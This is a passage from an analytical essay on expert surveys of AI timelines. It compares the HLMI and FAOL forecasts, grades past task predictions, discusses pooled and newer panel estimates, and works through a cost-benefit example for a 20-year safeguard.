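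A 2026 survey on the economic effects of AI identified people who gave contradictory answers and asked them to look again, which ESPAI's design rules out. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. For each outcome, such as GDP growth, they gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, each for 2030 and 2050.

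The team ran seven checks. Some tested for contradictions, such as an overall forecast far from the average implied by the person's own scenario probabilities, or unemployment and employment shares that added up to more than 100%. Others only tested for oddities, such as an effect of AI opposite to the direction more than 85% of participants expected. The team wrote to experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check, but not to members of the public. It explained the problem and invited them to revise, but said they could keep any answer they really believed.

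Only one failure led to exclusion. The three scenarios covered every possibility, so a person's overall forecast had to lie somewhere between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. If it didn't, and the person did not fix it, the team dropped that person's forecasts for the outcome. The effect on the median forecasts of annual GDP growth was as follows:

| Group | People, before and after | Overall, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2050 |
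|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 → 64 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 3.5% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 → 47 | 2.6% → 2.5% | 4.0% → 3.7% | 5.4% → 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 → 35 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 3.9% → 3.7% | 4.5% → 4.0% |
| Public | 401 → 261 | 2.4% → 2.4% | 3.8% → 3.5% | 5.0% → 4.5% |

The public's figures are the most interesting because nobody in that group had a chance to revise, so the changes come from exclusion alone. Excluding more than a third of the group left the overall forecast for 2030 unchanged and slightly lowered the forecasts for rapid progress. Forecasts of the size of the labour force also changed only slightly, though they tended to become more extreme.

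So a median can be nearly the same with and without the people who contradict themselves. Nobody can yet check whether these forecasts are accurate, because GDP growth in 2030 is still unknown. The result is also only slightly reassuring for ESPAI, whose contradiction is a difference between two medians, while the contradictions in the economic survey went in different directions and barely moved the median. If most ESPAI respondents would date occupations later than tasks, as the earlier estimate suggests, removing them would leave a small and unusual group.

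### The first two panels' task forecasts

The forecasts for narrower tasks come due much sooner than those for HLMI or FAOL, so we can check them.

In 2023, Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of the tasks, with the help of judges who decided when AI had achieved each one. At first sight, the 2016 panel did well. Its median dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six others. Only one task, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the panel's 90% interval. The panel had expected AI to write good high school history essays by 2023, and Alexander judged that AI did so that year.

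Levermore (2023) had reached a similar verdict in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and the panel had expected about 9. The panel's Brier score, which is its average squared error per task, was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been 0.26 if all the panel's dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times as close.

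These scores show that the panel got the general pace about right, but they are weaker evidence that it knew which tasks would come first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. AI had done 6 of the 24 tasks to which Levermore's method assigned a 10% chance, and 3 of the 7 to which it assigned a 50% chance. The correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.3, which could easily be luck with so few tasks. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a worse score, 0.31, but that was a single shuffle, and many shuffles would average about 0.27.

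The baseline of 31% is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody in 2016 knew what share would come true. Levermore's method was also hard on the respondents. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted this as a 10% chance within five and a half years, though a smooth curve through those two points would give a much higher chance.

The grades also depend on judgement calls. Levermore did not accept in February 2023 that AI could write a high-scoring school essay. If he had, the panel's score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought language models should not count for the two sorting tasks, because the descriptions seemed to require a particular kind of system. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15.

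The grading is also biased. The survey asked when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore could check only what labs had publicly done, and he suspected that AI had not beaten people at Angry Birds mainly because no lab had seriously tried. Some forecasts that look too early may therefore have been right. If so, respondents in 2016 tended to expect progress too late, even though their graded errors were evenly balanced between early and late.

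The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did much worse. Alexander found that AI had reached nine of the tasks, all sooner than the median forecast. That count overstates the panel's error, because the earliest median date in the 2022 round was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. But the panel had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. With 32 tasks, a well-calibrated panel should have seen about three such surprises at most. Alexander also marks video reconstruction and speech transcription as done when grading the 2016 panel but not the 2022 panel, and counting them would make the 2022 record worse.

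Some of the surprises had happened before the survey began. An AI system beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the 2022 panel expected this level of play in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would include only tasks AI hadn't yet done. That wouldn't explain the errors about ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed and which the judges found met five more milestones. The panel had expected these to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. The order in which the panel expected AI to achieve the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

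Alexander concludes that the 2016 panel was probably lucky. In his account, respondents choose a comfortable distance into the future, so both panels put moderately hard tasks five to ten years ahead, and for the 2016 panel this happened to be about right.

Incoherence doesn't explain well why one round was more accurate than the other. Both panels put FAOL many decades after HLMI, but one forecast tasks respectably and the other poorly. Two rounds are too few to establish any relationship, but they show that a panel with a serious contradiction about distant milestones can get the overall pace of nearer ones about right.

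AI may also be harder to predict than other subjects, even for people who practise. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, where the site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall. They also beat it on the 56 questions about AI, but by only 0.88 points. Alexander points out that the AI questions may just have been more difficult.

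### Mathematics by December 2026

The clearest new results are in mathematics, where it is easier to agree on whether AI has done something. The dates below for 2016 and 2022 are Alexander's medians. Those for 2023 come from Grace and colleagues' aggregate curves and from the waiting times listed in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

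| Task | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | 2023 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | not asked | not asked | 2050 |

An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026. This bears on the third task, which allows no further human help, so a strict grader would want to know how much people contributed to the proof. But other long-standing problems count too, and AI had already solved many of those. It seems safe to count the task as done, about 24 years before the 2023 panel's date.

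The Putnam competition asks students very hard questions with known solutions. AI that can answer questions professional mathematicians failed to solve for generations has very probably reached the level of the best entrants. If so, the 2022 panel did well with its date of 2027, while the 2023 panel's date was up to seven years too late and the 2016 panel's was about 25 years too late.

The second task is harder to grade. Grace and colleagues define it as proving publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and the AI must also come up with the theorems. Solving problems from a list that people wrote doesn't count, even if the proofs are good enough for any journal. Still, a forecast of 2045 now looks much too late.

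The 2016 panel also had the order wrong. It gave 28 of the 32 tasks an even chance of being achieved by 2026. The Putnam competition was one of the four it placed later, and the panel expected AI to master it 31 years after Angry Birds, which was still unbeaten when Alexander wrote.

Mathematics is an unrepresentative sample of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey because it gets attention for how badly the forecasts failed there. To assess the survey's accuracy properly, judges would need to grade all 39 tasks by the same standard, including mundane ones like phone banking. They would probably find smaller errors on most of them.

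### Which answer format came closer

The task questions came in the same two formats as the HLMI question, and the fixed-years wording usually gave later dates. Levermore doubted that this happened consistently. He compared ten tasks from the 2016 survey and found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

By his grading, AI had done three of these ten tasks by early 2023. For two of them, transcribing speech and explaining its moves in a game, the fixed-probabilities wording had given the earlier date, and AI did both tasks even sooner. For the third, the dates from the two wordings agreed. The fixed-probabilities wording therefore came closer on the two tasks where the dates differed, but two tasks are too few to justify choosing one format over the other.

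The wording with the earlier dates was also closer on the mathematics results. This is bound to happen when AI does something decades before anyone expected, and the reverse is true of tasks that take longer than expected. Comparing the dates therefore mostly measures whether progress on the chosen tasks was fast or slow.

Scoring probabilities would be fairer, and this has just become possible for the 2016 round. The fixed-years respondents gave the chance that AI would be able to do each task within 10 years, a period that ended in 2026. For example, they gave a 27.5% chance that AI would be able to compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 in that time, while the fixed-probabilities respondents gave an even chance. If many tasks had these same two answers, the fixed-probabilities wording would score better if AI could do more than about 39% of them by 2026, the midpoint between 27.5%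 and 50%, and the fixed-years wording would score better if AI could do fewer. The result would still reflect how fast AI happened to progress in one decade, but it would cover all 32 tasks, including those that AI still can't do.

### From tasks to HLMI and FAOL

A good or bad record of forecasting tasks is only indirect evidence about forecasts of the two milestones. Levermore warns that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to forecasts over several decades. HLMI also differs from a single task because it arrives only when AI can do the last remaining task. If AI learns to write essays five years earlier than forecast and to fold laundry five years later, the average error is zero, but HLMI may well arrive later than forecast.

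Levermore judges that AI progressed faster in writing and coding than the 2016 panel expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. Early success in language does little to bring HLMI closer if slow progress in robotics is delaying it. The open mathematics problem matters more, because it was one of the few milestones that the 2023 panel expected to take longer than HLMI.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change the HLMI date. The 2023 panel expected the mathematics task to take 27 years, but it took about 3, so the forecast was too long by a factor of 9. Suppose that errors in the two forecasts, measured as ratios, are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.3. We should then expect the 24-year wait for HLMI to be too long by a factor of 9^0.3, or about 1.9, which shortens it to about 12 years from 2023. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 19 years. Nobody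 has measured this correlation, but the smaller adjustment seems more reasonable because mathematics stands out for the very reason that its error was so large.

The same adjustment applies to FAOL. The 93-year wait falls to 48 years with a correlation of 0.3, and to 75 years with a correlation of 0.1. In each case, FAOL still takes nearly four times as long as HLMI. Evidence that the researchers underestimated AI is a reason to bring both dates forward, but it doesn't show which question they answered better, because both groups gave dates for the same kinds of task.

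The published 2023 answers might help a little with that. Some respondents who dated HLMI also dated the open mathematics problem, and about 80 of those who dated FAOL should have done so too. One could check whether the respondents who came closest on mathematics gave HLMI and FAOL dates less than 69 years apart. If they did, the gap might come mainly from people who had thought less about AI. However, because the mathematics task arrived so early, the test would favor anyone who expected every task to arrive early.

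Forecasts about jobs would be more useful because they use the same definition of automation as the FAOL question, but the earliest date they predict is about 2035. Until then, almost all the forecasts that can be checked are about tasks.

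## Which answer forecasting models and policymakers should use

Nobody can check the HLMI and FAOL forecasts against outcomes yet, so anyone who needs a date from ESPAI has to decide how to handle two different ones. They can use HLMI alone, use FAOL alone, pool the answers into one forecast, give both dates as a range, or rely on something other than the survey. Most people who cite a date give only the HLMI one.

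### What papers and reports use now

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, looked at 20 papers citing the 2024 preprint, from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and none gave a date only for FAOL. One of the six is about real interest rates, for which it should matter a lot whether advanced AI is 24 or 93 years away. Most of the 13 papers that gave neither date took no numbers from the survey, including one on how well the US government could respond to AI emergencies.

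Adamczewski worries that publishing two dates lets readers pick the one that suits them. If that were the main problem, a few sceptics would probably cite only FAOL, though seven papers are too few to be sure. Writers may choose HLMI simply because it comes first in the abstract and sounds more like what people mean by AGI.

80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts discusses both answers, but its summary table includes only the HLMI answer. The table does list the researchers' inconsistent answers as a weakness.

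*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published for US policymakers in April 2026, gives 2047 as the survey's median and then mentions 2116. It lists the 69-year gap among the limitations of expert surveys, but wrongly defines HLMI there as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom. In ESPAI, HLMI means every task. This error and the review's mistaken claim that FAOL requires deployment make the gap look more reasonable than it is, because automating most professions is much easier than deploying machines in all of them.

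The mistakes probably have little effect on the review's advice, which hardly depends on either date. The review rates specific dates as a low-robustness signal and the general shift towards earlier dates as a high-robustness one, and it recommends preparing for several scenarios. It also cites a 2025 assessment for Europe that considered it plausible for AGI to emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Both ESPAI medians are later than that. The review calls this assessment independent, but RAND published both documents and the assessment drew on the same evidence, so their agreement carries little weight.

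### HLMI alone

HLMI is closer than FAOL to how most people use the term AGI, and more than twice as many researchers estimated a date for it. The larger sample is a weak reason to prefer it, though, because most of the error is probably shared across respondents, and adding respondents doesn't reduce shared error.

In a footnote, 80,000 Hours argues that "all tasks" is more relevant to when AI might accelerate research. But ESPAI also asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, which is more relevant still, and respondents gave that a later date than HLMI. Someone who cares mainly about faster research should therefore use the date for that job. (AI could speed up research before it can do the whole job, as a separate footnote in the same review points out.)

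Better support for HLMI comes from what respondents said about progress in their own areas. Suppose that a researcher has worked in an area for *y* years and thinks it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level performance in that time. At the same pace, the rest will take

*y* × (1 − *f*) / *f* years.

A researcher who has seen a third of the necessary progress in ten years would expect the rest to take another twenty. The 2023 survey's median projection of 19 years comes from this kind of calculation, and it is close to the 24 years predicted directly for HLMI. People tend to be too optimistic when they directly predict how long something will take, and they often do better by extrapolating from past experience. So it is somewhat reassuring that the two methods give similar results.

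Direct forecasts and extrapolations from past progress did not always agree. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, compared direct forecasts of human-level AI, then 30 or 40 years away, with answers about past progress collected by the economist Robin Hanson. Most of the subfields he asked about had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years. By the formula above, the rest would take 180 to 380 years. In 2015, the same check would have suggested that even 2116 was too early.

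Progress may really have sped up since then. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 60% of respondents thought their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% thought the first half had been faster. Hanson's sample may also have been unrepresentative, because he asked only a few people, in conversation, and their answers matched his own views. Grace also considered that questions about the fraction of progress may be hopelessly hard and the answers meaningless. This is difficult to rule out when the method's estimates fell from centuries to 19 years in less than a decade.

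The 19-year projection ignores acceleration, so it is too long if progress keeps speeding up. It could also be too short, because it is a median across areas and HLMI requires even the slowest area to be finished. The projection is a modest reason to prefer 2047 to 2116, but respondents may still have had something easier than "every task" in mind when they dated HLMI.

### FAOL alone

Respondents estimated the date of FAOL right after thinking about specific jobs, which may have made their answers more realistic. FAOL also seems the natural choice for someone interested in employment.

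The FAOL answer is a problem because it shifts by decades between survey rounds and is partly a product of curve fitting. The latest year that AI Impacts asked about in the fixed-years wording was 2073, and those respondents gave FAOL an average probability of only 25% by then. Everything after 2073 in their forecasts comes from the fitted curves. When Adamczewski reran the published method for AI Impacts, the 50% date came out as 2110 instead of 2116. The 80% date came out as 2843, which probably doesn't reflect what researchers believe.

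Someone who likes how concrete the FAOL questions are could instead use the answers about single jobs. These dates are nearer, and a planner can pick the job that matters for the decision, such as truck driver for a retraining scheme. But they also shift between surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the dates for all four jobs moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but those for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson were still later than in 2016, and only the date for AI researcher was earlier.

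### A single pooled forecast

Adamczewski's own proposal is to combine the answers. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a curve to each respondent's three answers. Adamczewski uses curves that pass exactly through all three points, unlike the gamma curves in the published analysis, but this hardly changes the result.
2. Put the HLMI and FAOL curves together. Because fewer people answered on FAOL, Adamczewski resamples their curves until both questions count equally.
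3. For each year, take the median probability across all the curves, where the published analysis takes the mean.

The resulting forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Step 2 pools the questions, but step 3 also changes the dates. Averaging the two published curves separates these effects, because it pools the questions while keeping the means. In 2110, for example, HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%, so the pooled mean is 65%. The third row below comes from this kind of interpolation and is approximate. The other rows are from AI Impacts.

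| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, means | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, means | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, means | about 2036 | 2070s | well after 2110 |
| Pooled, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling explains nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073. Using medians barely changes the 50% date, but it moves the 20% date about 12 years later and the 80% date much earlier.

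Medians have this effect because they ignore how extreme the answers on either side are. Suppose five people put the chance of advanced AI by some year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32%, but the median is 5%. The two people who think advanced AI is likely have almost no influence on the median, although they may be right. Switching to medians probably also explains why 80,000 Hours gives a 20% chance of FAOL by 2079, whereas the mean curve reaches 20% in 2051.

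Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement but has "very low" confidence that using medians is. Adamczewski chose medians mostly because they give the same curve whether one aggregates years or probabilities. The 2048 date, which matters most to someone worried about early AI, depends heavily on that choice.

#### Does anyone believe 2073?

When FAOL respondents were asked directly about 2073, in the fixed-years wording, at least half gave a probability of 10% or less. In the fixed-probabilities wording, at least 85% of HLMI respondents dated a 50% chance to 2073 or earlier, and half dated it to 2043 or earlier. So as the date for a 50% chance, 2073 would be too early for the typical FAOL respondent and too late for the typical HLMI respondent, though a few people may agree with it.

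A pooled estimate can be useful even if it matches neither answer. If one thermometer shows 10 degrees and another shows 30, 20 may be the best guess. Adamczewski also points out that ESPAI already pools its two answer formats, which disagree by 17 years about HLMI, so objecting to pooling in principle would be inconsistent with the survey's own method. But the comparison fails if respondents misread one of the questions, because that question would then be like a broken thermometer.

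The case for pooling is mainly practical. People will remember one number whatever a paper reports, and a pooled number at least includes the answers that most papers leave out. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve, or saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That range alone could mislead a planner into taking 2048 as the earliest realistic date, when the forecast gives a 20% chance of an earlier one. Adamczewski's longer version is better because it adds that the middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

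### Both dates as a range

One could instead write that researchers expect advanced AI "between 2047 and 2116, depending on the question". This tells readers about the disagreement without the writer having to judge which question is better.

Each end of the range from 2047 to 2116 is a median, so the range is not a confidence interval, though it looks like one. The HLMI curve has 50% of its probability before 2047 and nearly 20% after 2116, while the FAOL curve has about 17% before 2047 and 50% after 2116. On either curve, only about a third of the probability is inside the range. A reader who takes 2047 as the early end of what researchers expect will badly underestimate the chance of AI before then.

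It is better to give the probabilities of both HLMI and FAOL for the same year. When asked about fixed years, for example, respondents gave an average chance of 35% for HLMI by 2043 and 12% for FAOL. A modeler can run the model once with each curve and see whether the output changes much. If the model needs a single curve, the pooled mean seems better than the pooled median, because it treats each question as equally likely to be the right one to trust and keeps the probability that a minority of respondents put on early dates.

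### Using neither

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considered ESPAI but built its own model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) quotes the survey's median as 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. It explains that it doesn't rely on experts because they disagree and most of them don't seem to have thought much about the question. The model extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. It also allows for AI speeding up AI research and for slower growth in computing power.

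A model like this has one clear advantage over a survey, because anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how the forecast changes. Nobody can look up why a survey respondent wrote "70 years".

But the model's output is not much more certain. After adjusting for factors the model leaves out, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That range covers 58 years, for a milestone much narrower than HLMI. The model covers general abilities only roughly. Its dates also depend on how the authors set it up, much as survey dates depend on wording. Changes in method moved full coding automation three to five years later than in their previous model, and the authors write that these changes affected their views more than new evidence did. Three months later, the AI Futures Project had moved back towards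 earlier dates.

Other models give dates decades before the FAOL date of 2116. The AI Futures Project lists Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of 2050, a model by Tom Davidson that gave 2040 but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, and a model from the research group Epoch AI that gives 2034. These results count somewhat against the FAOL date, but less than three independent results would, because all three models rest on similar estimates of how much computing power AGI requires.

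#### Newer panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed experts about AGI more recently, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050. The closeness of this date to 2047 does not mean that the surveys agree.

First, the date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Assuming it does, the panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60% for those years, which puts an even chance at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they multiply one median by another. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

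The definition also differs from that of HLMI. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. This excludes physical work and allows a higher cost than HLMI does, but the system must be commercially available and more than half of the panel must agree that it qualifies.

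HLMI would easily meet the requirements on ability and cost. Yet the panel's date is about ten years later than ESPAI's date for HLMI, even though the panel had seen two and a half more years of progress. The need for a product and a vote might explain a few of those years, and the panel consists of different people. But the difference looks like the same kind of problem as the gap between HLMI and FAOL, this time between two surveys. A planner who switches to the newer panel is still relying on an answer affected by wording, but sees only one wording.

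The panel's forecast is weak evidence about which ESPAI date is less accurate. The panel's definition mentions every non-physical occupation, and experts still didn't put the date in the next century. So asking about occupations isn't enough to produce a date like 2116.

The panel also seems to underestimate AI, as ESPAI's respondents did. On a set of hard programming problems, its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model had already reached 3.1 hours before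 the survey finished.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In another survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, but one year of accurate benchmark forecasts is limited evidence that their HLMI dates are right. Many of the forecasters were also junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, so they are not a neutral sample.

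These sources are more up to date than the 2023 survey, and a planner today should probably give them more weight. ESPAI is still useful because it has far more respondents and did not select them for their interest in the subject.

### Should a 20-year safeguard start now?

Policymakers can often make a decision without a specific date for advanced AI. Suppose that in late 2023 a government is considering a safeguard that takes 20 years to build, such as replacing the power grid's control systems with ones that advanced AI can't break into. It can start at once and finish in 2043, or wait ten years and finish in 2053. Suppose that the damage happens when advanced AI arrives, and that the safeguard helps only if it is finished by then.

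Starting work on the safeguard now makes a difference only if AI arrives between 2043 and 2053. If AI arrives earlier, the safeguard will be too late even if work starts now, and if AI arrives later, the safeguard will be ready even if work is delayed. The government therefore needs the probability that AI arrives between 2043 and 2053, not the median arrival date.

The raw fixed-years answers that AI Impacts lists are enough to estimate the chance that each milestone arrives between 2043 and 2053. The average probability of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40, a rise of about one percentage point a year, which gives roughly a 10% chance for that decade. For FAOL, the average was 12.3% within 20 years and 24.7% within 50, or about 0.4 points a year, which gives about 4%. These probabilities differ by a factor of only two and a half, compared with nearly four for the median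 waiting times. The gap is smaller still in the published curves, which include both answer formats and give roughly 11% and 7%.

Let *p* be this probability, *L* the loss that the safeguard would prevent, and *c* the extra cost of starting now instead of in ten years. Starting now is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If the safeguard would prevent a loss of $1,000 billion, starting now has an expected benefit of $100 billion according to the HLMI answers, $40 billion according to the FAOL answers, and $70 billion if the government averages the two. What it should do then depends on the cost:

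| Extra cost of starting now | HLMI | FAOL | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Start | Start | Start |
| $60 billion | Start | Wait | Start |
| $150 billion | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The choice of answer changes the decision only if the extra cost is between 4% and 10% of the loss. Neither limit is precise, because the shared error seems to be large, but many decisions will fall far outside that range.

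Cheap preparations will usually fall in the top row. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends investing in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and ways of tracking their progress, because these make sense no matter when AGI arrives. Strict safety requirements are more likely to fall in the middle row. The review warns that badly designed rules could favour large companies over startups and discourage useful research, and that these harms are hard to measure. A government that can split an expensive project into stages may be able to postpone the choice by starting with a design phase cheap enough to justify on either answer.

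Waiting for clearer signs of advanced AI works less well for safeguards that take decades than for other policies. The review suggests that governments can adjust labour policy as they observe effects on jobs, if the necessary programmes are already in place. A safeguard that takes 20 years would need a sign at least 20 years in advance.

#### When the assumptions change

The result is different if AI does harm every year instead of all at once. Starting now would then help in every year from 2043 to 2053 in which AI has already arrived, even if it arrived before 2043. The probability that AI has arrived averages about 40% over that decade for HLMI and 14% for FAOL, so starting now avoids an expected 4 years of unprotected exposure under the HLMI answer and 1.4 under the FAOL answer. The answers now differ by a factor of nearly three, and the choice between them matters for more decisions.

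The safeguard has about a 65% chance of being ready in time under the HLMI answers and 88% under the FAOL answers, so if the alternative is never to build it, the later date is the stronger argument for building it. Expecting AI later can therefore be a reason to do more on slow projects, though people who expect it later often take this as a reason to do less.

A government that starts a 20-year safeguard in December 2026 would finish in 2046, or in 2056 if it waited ten years. The 2026 panel's dates imply roughly a 15% chance that AGI arrives between those years, so they support starting now more strongly than either ESPAI answer does. Forecasts that AI will arrive much earlier weaken the case for starting now. If AI that can break into the grid is likely by the early 2030s, a 20-year safeguard will probably be too late whenever it starts. The government should then look for one it can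 finish in five years.
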